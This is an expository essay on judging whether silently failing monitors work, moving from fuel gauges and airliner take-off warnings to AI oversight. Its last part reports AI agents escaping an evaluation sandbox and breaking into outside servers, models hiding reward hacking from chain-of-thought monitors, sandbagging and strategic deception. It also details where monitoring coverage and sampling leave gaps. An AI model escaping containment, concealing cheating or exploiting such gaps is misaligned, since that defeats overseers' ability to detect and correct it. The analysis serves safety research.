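Barnett defends the stricter answer, that a person is justified in trusting a source only if they already have justification for thinking it reliable. On this view, Roxanne's attempt to certify her gauge raises no special problem, because she was not justified in believing its fuel readings to begin with.

Barnett's main argument is that if Roxanne may believe the tank is full, it is hard to deny that she may conclude the gauge is reliable. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads full, she seems justified in believing that the gauge is right today. If this happens on each of ten days, she seems justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in ten days, which is good evidence that it is reliable. A defender of default trust has to reject one of these steps. They might say that Roxanne may believe the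 tank is full but not that the gauge is right, although she can see that this follows, or that she may believe the gauge has a flawless record but should have no opinion about whether it is reliable. Barnett finds both replies hard to accept.

An alarm for a rare hazard is an easier case than Roxanne's fuel gauge, because the last step of the argument, from a correct record to a working monitor, fails even if the earlier steps hold. After a hundred silent shifts in the example, the monitor is about 98% likely to have missed nothing but only 86% likely to work, because there was probably no hazard to miss. A supervisor can therefore be justified in believing that every silent shift was safe without being committed to believing that the monitor works. A fuel gauge has to follow a level that keeps changing, so a broken one would soon be wrong, and ten correct readings would be evidence that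 it works if Roxanne could know they were correct.

White's result also appears to favour evidence first. He concluded that an appearance can justify a belief only if the person already has justification for thinking the appearance is not misleading, though several philosophers have disputed his argument. For a rare hazard, this requirement is easy to meet. Even if the monitor is certainly dead, the chance that it will be silent through a hazard in the next shift is only 1 in 1,000. But the supervisor's confidence then comes from the hazard's rarity, and they could have had it without a monitor.

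Under the strict view, supervisors don't have to test everything themselves. If maintenance staff who inspect similar monitors find 1 in 20 of them dead, that is a reasonable basis for the 95% in the example, and it doesn't depend on this monitor's silence. Supervisors can also use reports from colleagues. Philosophers disagree about whether people need independent evidence before believing what others tell them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*), but a supervisor usually has some evidence of whether the maintenance staff know their job.

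With instruments, it therefore seems better to require evidence of reliability than to trust by default. The main objection, that this leads to scepticism, has little force when the person can draw on their own senses, maintenance records and other people. Default trust is more plausible for a supervisor's first minutes in the control room, before they can ask anyone. If they ask and learn that nobody has any record of the monitor's condition, that should worry them.

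### When more is at stake

Brian Weatherson (2024) argues in *Knowledge* that what a person knows depends partly on what they are trying to decide. He holds that people can properly take whatever they know as given in every inquiry they are conducting or ought to be conducting. On this view, a navigator with a silent alarm might know that the ship is on track while deciding when to have dinner, but no longer know it while deciding whether to steer close to a shoal in the dark. The alarm has not changed, but an error in the second decision could sink the ship.

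On a more traditional view, the navigator knows as much as before, and only the sensible course of action has changed. On both views, it is usually sensible to check, and higher stakes do not change the probability that the monitor works. If that probability is 0.86 after a hundred silent shifts, it is 0.86 whether a failure would spoil a batch of paint or kill someone.

### Relying on a monitor without believing in it

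A supervisor can decide whether to rely on a monitor without deciding whether they believe it works. Suppose a check of the process always costs the same and always finds a hazard if there is one, and a hazard lasts for only one shift. Checking during a silent shift is then worthwhile if the harm from a missed hazard, divided by the cost of a check, is greater than the figure in the last column. If hazards persist, the calculation for infrequent checking gives the best interval between checks.

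| Probability that the monitor works | Chance of a hazard in a silent shift | Check if a missed hazard is worse than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9,900 | 9,900 checks |
| 0.95 (at the start) | 1 in 6,800 | 6,800 checks |
| 0.86 (after 100 silent shifts) | 1 in 4,500 | 4,500 checks |
| 0.39 (after a missed hazard as well) | 1 in 1,500 | 1,500 checks |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 checks |

If a missed hazard is as bad as 5,000 checks, the supervisor can reasonably rely on the monitor's silence at first, but after a hundred silent shifts, the silence alone is reason to start checking. If a missed hazard is as bad as 20,000 checks, they should check every silent shift even if they are certain that the monitor works, because a working monitor still misses a tenth of hazards.

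On these figures, it can also be reasonable for a supervisor to rely on a monitor that is probably broken. If a missed hazard is as bad as 1,200 checks, a supervisor with no monitor should check every shift. But if they have a silent monitor with a 39% chance of working, the check is no longer quite worth doing. This is reliance in the full sense, because the supervisor skips the check on account of the monitor's silence.

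This is sensible only within a narrow range of costs, and the calculation ignores that checks also reveal whether the monitor misses things, which is a reason to check more often. The calculation also needs a probability, and a supervisor with no evidence about the monitor has none to put into the table. That supervisor can only choose a rate of checking that would be tolerable whether the monitor is working or has failed.

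A supervisor who relies on a monitor in this way has decided how to spend their own time, and they should be careful how they record that decision. If they write "monitor working" in the log, the next supervisor may take the entry as independent evidence and check less because of it. "Monitor silent, not tested" is accurate and lets the next supervisor decide for themselves how much to check.

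## How to test a monitor that can fail without notice

A supervisor who logs a monitor as "silent, not tested" cannot tell from its silence whether it still works. Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by designing the monitor so that its failures produce a signal, or by testing it periodically to see whether it responds.

Some failures are easy to notice. If a smoke detector sounds all night for no reason, somebody will replace it the next day. Much of the engineering consists of making silent failures just as easy to notice.

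### Making breakdowns show

Many monitors have a circuit or program that checks their parts and lights a fault lamp when one stops working. This self-test catches only the faults that the designers anticipated, and only while it still works itself.

A monitor can also send a short message at regular intervals, such as every minute, to show that it is running. A separate receiver raises the alarm if a message fails to arrive, so the supervisor learns of a failed monitor within about a minute instead of at the next hazard. But the message shows only that the part that sends it is running. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty kept sending positions until the ship ran aground, and a device that checked only whether positions were arriving would not have detected the fault. The message is a better test if it depends on as much of the monitor as possible. For example, it might include the latest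 sensor reading, because a working sensor's readings usually fluctuate slightly, and an unchanging reading suggests that the sensor has frozen.

Another approach is to make a loss of power trigger the alarm. Railways have long done this with track circuits. A small current flows through the rails of a section of track and holds a relay closed, which lets the signal show clear. When a train enters, its wheels short-circuit the rails, the relay opens and the signal turns to danger. A dead battery or a cut wire has the same effect, so these breakdowns stop trains instead of letting them collide. However, rust or crushed leaves on the rails can insulate the wheels, and then the relay stays closed with a train on the line. The design also turns breakdowns into false alarms, which reduce compliance.

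The last option is to install two monitors. If each is broken 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be broken about 0.01% of the time. In practice, the same power fault, manufacturing defect or careless technician may disable both. If one failure in ten does so, both will be broken about 0.1% of the time, which is a tenth as often as a single monitor would be, rather than a hundredth. If the hazard is rare, both monitors are silent nearly all the time, so comparing them seldom reveals that one has broken, and somebody still has to test them.

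### How often to run a proof test

A proof test makes the device do its job, or something close to it. Suppose a device fails silently at a rate of λ per year, and somebody tests it every T years and repairs it at once if it is dead. Just after a test it works. At a time t later, the chance that it has died is about λt, provided that this number is small. The chance rises steadily from zero to λT just before the next test, so on average it is

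λT/2.

The standard approximation for the chance that a device has failed when a hazard occurs is half the rate of silent failures multiplied by the time between tests. At 0.02 silent failures a year, or one in 50 years of service, the chance is 1% with yearly tests and about 0.08% with monthly ones.

The formula supplies the number that was missing when the chance of a dead monitor was simply assumed to be 5%.

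But this assumes that the test finds every silent failure. If it finds only nine in ten, and the rest stay hidden until the owner replaces the device after ten years, the hidden failures accumulate at 0.002 a year. Over the ten years, they add an average of one percentage point to the probability that the device has failed, however often anyone runs the test.

| Testing | Average chance of being dead, perfect test | Average chance of being dead, test that finds 90% of failures |
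|---|---|---|
| None for ten years | 9% | 9% |
| Yearly | 1% | 1.9% |
| Monthly | 0.08% | 1.1% |
| Weekly | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Running the imperfect test weekly instead of monthly achieves almost nothing. The owner would do better to find a test that checks more of the device.

Testing can also leave a monitor disabled. If one test in a thousand leaves the device switched off until the next test, that adds 0.1% to its average unavailability, which is more than the total for perfect monthly tests. The formula also assumes that a failure lasts until somebody finds it and that hazards arrive independently of failures. If the event that kills the monitor also brings on the hazard, the monitor will be dead when someone needs it, and the average will greatly understate the risk.

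Finally, someone has to know the failure rate, λ. A person with one alarm cannot learn from it that such alarms fail once in 50 years. That figure has to come from people who test many similar devices and record how many have failed.

Two airliner crashes, 21 years apart, cast doubt on most of these assumptions. Both aircraft were McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82s, also called MD-82s. In both cases, the crew tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing enough lift at low speed, and the alarm for that mistake did not sound.

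### Northwest flight 255

Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed just after taking off from Detroit on 16 August 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) found that the pilots had skipped the taxi checklist, which began with the flaps and slats. The first officer would normally have extended the flaps as the aircraft left the ramp, but around then he was listening to new airport information, and he then had to work out whether the aircraft was too heavy for a newly assigned runway.

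The take-off warning was supposed to sound a horn and a recorded voice naming the fault if a crew advanced the throttles with the flaps up. It didn't, because the part of the warning unit that produced it had no electricity. Investigators worked this out partly from the stall warning on the cockpit recording. The aircraft had two stall warnings on separate power supplies, and when both worked, their recordings of the word "stall" played slightly out of step. The cockpit recording had only one voice, so one stall warning had failed. The failed one shared its power supply with the take-off warning, which had no duplicate.

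The warning unit checked about 80% of its internal components and lit a lamp in the cockpit if one failed. The designers had meant the lamp to tell mechanics when to replace the unit, so the program ignored a loss of external power, which was not a fault in the unit. When investigators cut that power on a similar aircraft, the lamp stayed dark, although the manufacturer's safety analysis had stated that it would light. An FAA engineer testified that the agency would have approved the design even with a correct analysis, because it regarded the warning as non-essential, since pilots had other ways to check their flaps.

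The alarm had lost power at a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat. The NTSB could not determine whether someone had pulled the breaker, it had tripped, or it had stopped conducting while still looking closed. If it was open, the crew could have seen it, but the first officer checked the panels for no more than two seconds, and the breaker may have opened later. If tarnish on its contacts was blocking the current, the crew could not have seen the fault. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that in 1989 the manufacturer asked the NTSB to reopen the case, claiming that the same pilots may have disconnected a similar alarm on another aircraft two days before the crash.

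Northwest required crews to test the warning when they took over an aircraft, after an overnight stop, and in a few other situations. The accident crew should therefore have tested it in Minneapolis, several flights earlier. A pilot riding in the cockpit heard the warning "flaps, flaps" after the plane landed at Saginaw, about two hours before the crash, so the system was working then. A test at the gate in Detroit would have caught the failure if the system had already lost power, but nobody knows when that happened.

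About two weeks after the crash, McDonnell Douglas advised all operators of the type to test the warning before every flight. This is a good test because an aircraft at the gate normally has its flaps up, so the crew can create the condition the warning is meant to detect just by pushing the throttles forward. The NTSB supported the check as an interim measure until warning systems could report their own failures, and it recommended changing the aircraft's fault lamp. It also pointed out that a test before departure can't detect a failure that happens during the taxi.

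### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, Spanair flight 5022 crashed on take-off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, describes the events in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*. The crew had taxied out once that afternoon with the flaps correctly set, but turned back because the outside air temperature probe was reading 104 °C. Mechanics disconnected the probe's heater, which the rules allowed because no icing was forecast, and the crew set off again well behind schedule.

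On this flight the crew left the flaps up. The first officer was about to read out the flap item on a checklist when the captain told him to ask for permission to taxi. On the final checklist he read out "eleven", the correct flap setting, although the flaps were at zero. The take-off warning did not sound. The aircraft climbed to about 40 feet and came down 14 seconds after its nose wheel left the runway.

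The hot probe may have been a sign that the warning was not working. One relay signaled to both the probe heater and the take-off warning whether the aircraft was on the ground. Current held the relay in its ground position. Without current, a spring returned it to the flight position, which turned the heater on and the warning off. This is the opposite of a track circuit, in which a loss of current sets the signal to stop. A relay stuck in the flight position would explain both the hot probe and the silent warning, but CIAIAC treated this only as a possibility.

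The probe had overheated on the ground five times in the previous two days, and crews had noticed only the last two. Neither they nor the mechanics had much reason to connect the overheating with the take-off warning. Wiring diagrams showed the heater's link to the relay, but the maintenance manual's fault-finding steps covered only a heater that failed to warm the probe in flight. Boeing, which by then was responsible for the aircraft type, had far better evidence of the connection. Between 2000 and 2008, operators had reported to Boeing 103 cases of abnormal probe temperatures, and replacing the relay had fixed 71 of them. In another six cases, a hot probe had coincided with a failed test of the take-off warning.

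Spanair required its crews to test the warning only before the first flight of the day. The crew had presumably done so that morning in Barcelona, and the warning probably passed because the probe was at a normal temperature then. They very likely did not test it again in Madrid. CIAIAC thought that if the relay was at fault, a test there would probably have revealed it. Nearly 21 years earlier, the manufacturer had advised operators to test the warning before every flight. All US operators had adopted this advice by May 1988, according to Defense Daily, but CIAIAC found that two of five other European airlines flying the type did not test before every flight either.

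In October 2008, the European Aviation Safety Agency required the test before every flight, and Spanair changed its manual that month. The FAA told U.S. airlines about the European order in a safety alert.

If the relay was at fault, the accident also violates the assumption that hazards arise independently of monitor failures. The same fault that disabled the warning also heated the probe, so the crew returned to the stand, and the interruption and delay made them more likely to forget to set the flaps. A more reliable relay would have reduced both the risk of losing the warning and the risk of forgetting the flaps.

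Testing has another limit, because maintenance can itself disable an alarm. In June 2007, the crew of an MD-83 took off from Lanzarote with the flaps and slats retracted. The aircraft rolled up to about 60 degrees to either side before the crew regained control. The take-off warning had not worked since maintenance the night before, when somebody left a circuit breaker open. The crew later had trouble spotting the open breaker because mechanics had used it so often that its white warning band had turned grey.

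In July 2009, another Spanish crew noticed a hot probe while taxiing in Palma de Mallorca, remembered the Madrid accident and tested the warning, which failed. They checked the flaps themselves and took off knowing that the warning was not working. When mechanics tested the warning in Barcelona, it worked. They still replaced the relay, as their instructions required, and the probe did not overheat again. When a fault is intermittent, a passed test is good evidence that the warning is working at that moment, but much weaker evidence that it will work at the next take-off.

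### Seeded tests

Pushing an airliner's throttles forward shows whether its takeoff warning works at all. If a monitor has to recognise many different hazards, some hard to see, supervisors also need to know how many it misses. A seeded test presents the monitor with a known hazard, or an imitation of one, to see whether it signals.

Airport security tests its luggage screeners this way. The software can insert a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener is the monitor here, and presses a button to signal a threat. The machine then displays a message that the threat was fictitious and records a hit or a miss. Real bombs are so rare that, without these tests, an airport might never learn its screeners' miss rate.

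Like a real alarm, a single pass shows that the monitor was working at that moment. Its accuracy takes far more tests to establish.

Suppose a monitor misses a fraction p of hazards. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

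p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a monitor misses nothing in n tests, we can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below 3/n. After 60 tests without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as 5%, because a monitor that misses one hazard in twenty would pass all 60 tests about 5% of the time. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 tests without a miss, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single miss in 60 tests raises the upper limit from 5% to about 8%.

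The same arithmetic applies to the rate of silent failures. If a maintenance department has monitored its alarms for a combined 50 years of service and found none dead, the rate could still be 0.06 a year, three times the figure in the proof-test example.

The rule depends on the tests being independent and fair. Sixty pictures of the same pistol are closer to one test than to sixty. If the 60 tests cover six kinds of weapon equally, each kind gets only ten, and a screener who misses a quarter of plastic explosives still has about a 6% chance of detecting all ten. The tests are fair if the seeded hazards are as hard for the monitor to detect as real ones. Screeners who see the same library of pictures for months may come to recognise the pictures, or the slightly unnatural way they sit in a bag. Their scores will then improve while their ability to find a real bomb stays the same.

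### What a passed test leaves open

Many devices have a press-to-test button, but the user may not know what it tests. On some devices, it only lights the lamp or sounds the horn. A person who presses it every morning will find a burnt-out bulb but could go for years without noticing a dead sensor. Pressing the button more often does not help find failures that it doesn't test for.

Inserted X-ray pictures have a similar gap, because the software adds them after the scan and so they test only the screener. If the scanner has started to produce murky images of dense objects, an inserted picture of a gun may still look sharp. To test both the scanner and the screener, someone has to send a bag containing a real object through the machine, which takes more time and is therefore likely to happen less often.

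Even a test of the whole chain covers only the hazards somebody thought to include. The engineers who designed Uber's automated driving system did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. If the same engineers had written its tests, they could easily have put every pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the system might have passed thousands of tests. The rule of three would then have given a very low upper limit on the miss rate, but that limit would have applied only to pedestrians in crosswalks. Having someone other than the designer choose the tests reduces this risk, as does adding every hazard the monitor has missed in service, but neither helps with hazards that nobody has yet imagined or met.

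## How far the reliability of learned AI monitors can be known

Companies that build AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, increasingly use other AI models to monitor them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, governments and outside organisations already use such monitors when they train, test and deploy AI systems. These monitors are learned rather than written as rules, so engineers cannot read them to find out what they will miss. Engineers have to measure the hit rate by testing, and there is little genuine misconduct to test the monitors on.

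### Activation probes

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. An activation probe is a small classifier that scores such a list for a pattern linked to unwanted behaviour.

To train a probe for deception, researchers collect examples labelled honest or deceptive, run the model on them and record the activations. The simplest probe gives each number x a weight w and adds up the results:

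score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂x₈₁₉₂ + b.

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until deceptive examples score high and honest ones low. The probe then scores each token in a new response and flags the response if the average score exceeds a threshold. Running the probe takes very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained probes to detect deception by Llama 3.3 70B. They used simple training examples, such as responses to instructions to be honest or to lie, then tested the probes on more realistic cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught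 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

When bad transcripts are rare, most of a probe's flags can be false alarms even if its error rates are low. If 200 of a million transcripts are bad, a probe with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 190 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its flags are correct, so the probe needs a second check to sort them.

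Researchers have also built probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. Such a probe can detect the cheating even if nothing the model writes reveals it.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second model that receives this reasoning, usually with the first model's actions and a written description of what counts as misconduct. It returns a verdict or a suspicion score. If a coding agent changes a test so that its faulty program passes, the edit may look like routine maintenance, but the agent may have written beforehand that it could not fix the program and would change the test instead.

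In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much it helps a monitor to read a model's reasoning. They used GPT-4o to monitor a newer, stronger model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks, for example by making a program exit before its tests ran. GPT-4o caught about 95% of these cheats when it could read the reasoning and about 60% when it saw only the actions.

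A later OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found the same advantage across a broader set of tests and concluded that leading models are "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. A developer can therefore sometimes replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is similarly capable and easier to monitor, but uses more computation. The paper also found that a weak monitor does better with more computing time, and that it gains more from that time when it can read the model's reasoning.

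### Why a test score may not carry over

A hit rate of 95% applies only to the examples in the test. A probe trained on lies about finance may have learned to recognise deception, or partly to recognise finance, and testing it on more lies about finance would not show which. OpenAI is still assessing whether its own probes can detect unfamiliar forms of misconduct, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

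The monitored model also changes. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, and a newly trained model may represent the same things with different numbers, so developers train new probes for new models. The problem is harder to notice when an existing model is trained further, because its activations may shift only a little. The old probe then keeps producing scores of the usual size, with no error message, while its hit rate falls.

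Retraining can also change what a model writes in its reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was less monitorable than earlier ones. Developers sometimes accept such a loss deliberately. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses process supervision, which trains a model on the steps of its reasoning as well as on its answers. This might make the model safer but its reasoning less useful to a monitor. The Forum allows that it may still be the right choice.

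Testers also have few real cases of misconduct to work with, and cannot always tell which cases are real. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* notes that researchers often have to use rough rules to decide whether an agent misbehaved, and that the resulting mistakes make their estimates less reliable. When misconduct is rare, even a few mistakes matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct and the labellers find all of them, but also wrongly label 1% of the other 980 as misconduct. A monitor that never made a mistake would flag only 20 of the 30 or so transcripts labelled as misconduct, so its measured detection rate would be about 67%.

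A further difficulty applies only to monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which need not include whatever led the model to act. A model can write that a request is illegal and should be refused, then carry it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations endorsed this kind of monitoring but acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour. According to Crouse (2025), in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, they also did not know how far its success so far depended on models needing to reason in writing. The plan has to appear somewhere in the written steps if the task is too hard to do without them, but if writing it down is only a habit, later training could remove that habit without making the model less capable.

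### When the monitored model can adapt

A model may behave differently if its input suggests that somebody is testing it, whereas a fire burns the same way whether or not there is a smoke detector in the room.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that often reasoned about what an evaluation was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One might have expected the opposite, with models behaving better under test and making the results too flattering. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them. But a supervisor who wants to know how often a particular model will misbehave cannot assume that the test figure errs in a particular direction.

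Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable. Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor found cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The monitor then raised fewer flags, which a developer who saw only the number of flags could easily have taken for progress.

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has observed agents exploiting rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. OpenAI therefore keeps a training example in training when its misalignment monitors flag it, and leaves the model's reward unchanged. This removes one incentive to conceal misconduct but sometimes rewards the misconduct.

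Redwood Research's *SOTA alignment assessments* argues that a clean result should reassure people only if the test reliably detects misaligned models. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and the model passes a test that never fails a well-behaved one. If the test catches 90% of misaligned models, the chance falls to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%. The evaluator therefore needs to know what share of misaligned models the test catches, and estimating that share raises the same difficulties again.

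### OpenAI's layered system

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the monitoring system that the company expanded after the incident. The system first runs checks that use few resources on a lot of activity, then runs more resource-intensive checks on whatever looks suspicious.

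| Stage | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The agent's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to the reviewing model, with a random 5% of the rest |
| Reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Suspicious cases go to an investigating agent |
| Investigating agent | The agent's full history, and code run in isolation | It can alert people directly or, for sensitive work, pass the case on |
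| Automated investigation | Transcripts compared with network logs and other records | The security investigator decides whether to alert a person |
| Human responders | The evidence and the affected systems | They contain the incident if necessary |

OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Two important kinds of work skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model: reinforcement learning (training by reward) on OpenAI's most advanced models, and internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit reports that, for both, the reviewing model checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

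A case normally has to get through every stage before a person hears of it, so a later stage can miss misconduct that an earlier one caught. If the probes catch 95% of misconduct and the next two stages each recognise 90% of what reaches them, the system catches about 77%. The later stages reduce false alarms. If each dismisses 90% of the false alarms it receives, the 10,000 from the probes shrink to 100. For work that skips the probes, the same hit rates give 81%, so sending everything straight to the reviewing model removes one chance of a miss but uses much more computing.

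These percentages are illustrative. A test of one stage, however good, does not measure the hit rate of the whole system. Multiplying the stages' hit rates together is correct only if the cases that are hard for one stage are no harder than usual for the next.

### What a 5% sample can find

The random sample checks for misconduct that the probes cannot see. In the example with a million transcripts, the probes flag 190 of the 200 bad ones and miss 10. A 5% sample of the unflagged activity gives the reviewing model about 49,500 more transcripts to read. Each of the 10 has a 95% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

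1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Even with this extra reading, the sample will probably contain none of the transcripts the review is meant to find. If the reviewing model recognises only 80% of such transcripts when it reads them, the chance of finding any falls to about a third.

A 5% sample of transcripts has a 95% chance of missing an agent that misbehaves only once, but it is much more likely to reveal a persistent blind spot. If the probes miss 10 similar transcripts every day, a week's samples have a 97% chance of including at least one. Finding one is often enough, because it shows the developer what to look for in the rest. Similarly, if hundreds of agents take part in one incident and each has its own transcript, the sample will almost certainly include some of those transcripts.

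A sample in which the reviewing model finds nothing also limits how many bad transcripts the probes are likely to have missed. If they had missed 60, the sample would have included at least one of them about 95% of the time. Provided the reviewing model would have recognised them, a clean sample is therefore fairly good evidence that the probes missed fewer than 60, but it cannot show that they missed none.

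Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of part of its internal traffic, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). At that rate, the chance of including at least one of 10 bad transcripts is about 2%. Earlier in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and the transcripts of those incidents were in the part of the traffic that was reviewed only by sampling.

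### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran the new system on the agents' recorded behaviour from July and found that it would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop them. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

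A replay like this can show that the current monitors recognise one recorded sequence of events. This is useful to know, because a failure would have been strong evidence against them. OpenAI can also repeat the replay after every system update to check that the update has not undone the improvement.

One success in one test is very weak evidence about the hit rate. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, it is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95%. Even that assumes a fair test, and the people who strengthened the monitors already knew how this incident had unfolded, so they could have kept adjusting the system until it raised the alarm. A better test would use an incident they had not seen.

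The replay also leaves out the main reason the monitors raised no alarm in July. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors in the internal cybersecurity evaluations where the incident began, so even perfect monitors would have missed it. In the replay, the monitors were running and received the right transcripts.

A live case in September gives better evidence on this point, because the monitors were checking a model's behaviour as it happened and their alert reached someone who acted on it. During an OpenAI training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

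But successes alone are not enough to calculate a hit rate. If the monitors had missed the escape and nobody else had noticed it, there would have been no September case to report. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, tests the monitors on simulated attacks and has people try to defeat them. These checks can reveal misses as well as hits, so a supervisor would learn more from their results than from a list of incidents the monitors caught.

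### Coverage as working state

A monitoring system for a large company's agents can work for some of them and be absent for others, unlike a smoke detector, which is either working or not at any moment. Coverage, the share of activity that reaches the system, therefore describes its condition better than "working" or "not working" does.

If misconduct is spread evenly over all activity, the share caught is the monitor's coverage multiplied by its hit rate on the activity it covers. METR estimated in October 2026 that, before the expansion, OpenAI's monitors had covered roughly 75% to 94% of one class of its internal agent traffic and 99.2% of another. At 75% coverage, a monitor with a 95% hit rate would catch 71% of misconduct, and one with a 99% hit rate would catch only 74%.

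Coverage is far easier to establish than accuracy, because measuring it doesn't require finding or inventing examples of misconduct. A company can count the transcripts its agents produced and those the monitors reviewed, then investigate the difference. This requires a complete record of the agents' activity from outside the monitoring system. Without one, activity that never reached the monitors may also be missing from the total.

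Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research examined the earlier version of OpenAI's system in July and August and found that it may have failed to review about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found. It now monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says most of its high-risk internal use happens where it can be monitored, but gives no percentage.

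Average coverage can also mislead, because misconduct may be concentrated where coverage is poorest. The Hugging Face incident began in unmonitored evaluations. An agent is more likely than usual to attack the wrong computer system during an evaluation that encourages such attacks, so a gap in monitoring there matters far more than an equal gap in routine office work.

The alert also has to reach somebody. Where OpenAI has set the system to call people, its most urgent alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. But outside the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI has limited these calls to working hours, and it has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. An alert at midnight may therefore go unheard, like the Royal Majesty's chirp in the empty chart room, although some critical alerts can pause the affected work automatically.

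OpenAI's staff do not routinely review flagged cases from outside customers, who can have alerts sent to their own security teams instead. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for these customers, warns that monitoring may miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test separate claims about their monitors. One claim is that the monitors cover every internal use, another that they would detect an agent operating out of control, and another that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Keeping these apart prevents a company from answering a question about coverage with a figure for accuracy.

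### How well models review other models

Most stages in OpenAI's system are themselves language models, so their reliability depends on how well such models judge transcripts. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives the main figures from a study published in November 2026. AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking in records of agents' work, although subtle cases got through. They caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The researchers constructed all the sandbagging cases, so the sandbagging figure measures how well auditors detect what researchers think sandbagging looks like.

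The auditors also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct detections, so about 40% of their flags were correct. If misconduct is rarer in real traffic than in the study, that share would be lower, and human reviewers would spend even more of their time on transcripts without misconduct.

The instructions given to a reviewing model can also narrow what it reports. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, more urgent problem, such as a collapsed lung with pressure building in the chest. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the urgent problem almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned the urgent problem in between 8% and 53% of cases. When told to report only the nodule, they never mentioned the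 urgent problem.

The last result is just obedience. The middle one is more worrying, because a model asked for a detailed work-up is still free to mention a collapsed lung. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios, and one of the seven models Shin tested across the study was largely unaffected. None of these models was monitoring other models for misconduct. Still, a reviewing model told to look for deception and unauthorised actions might leave some other danger out of its report because nobody asked about it, even if it would recognise that danger when asked.

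A test would reveal this weakness only if the testers planted something dangerous that the instructions do not mention. In 24 of his cases, Shin also asked a second model to look for anything the first had left out, and it restored every omitted finding. Doing the same for a monitor would require a second review of every transcript and would probably produce more false alarms.

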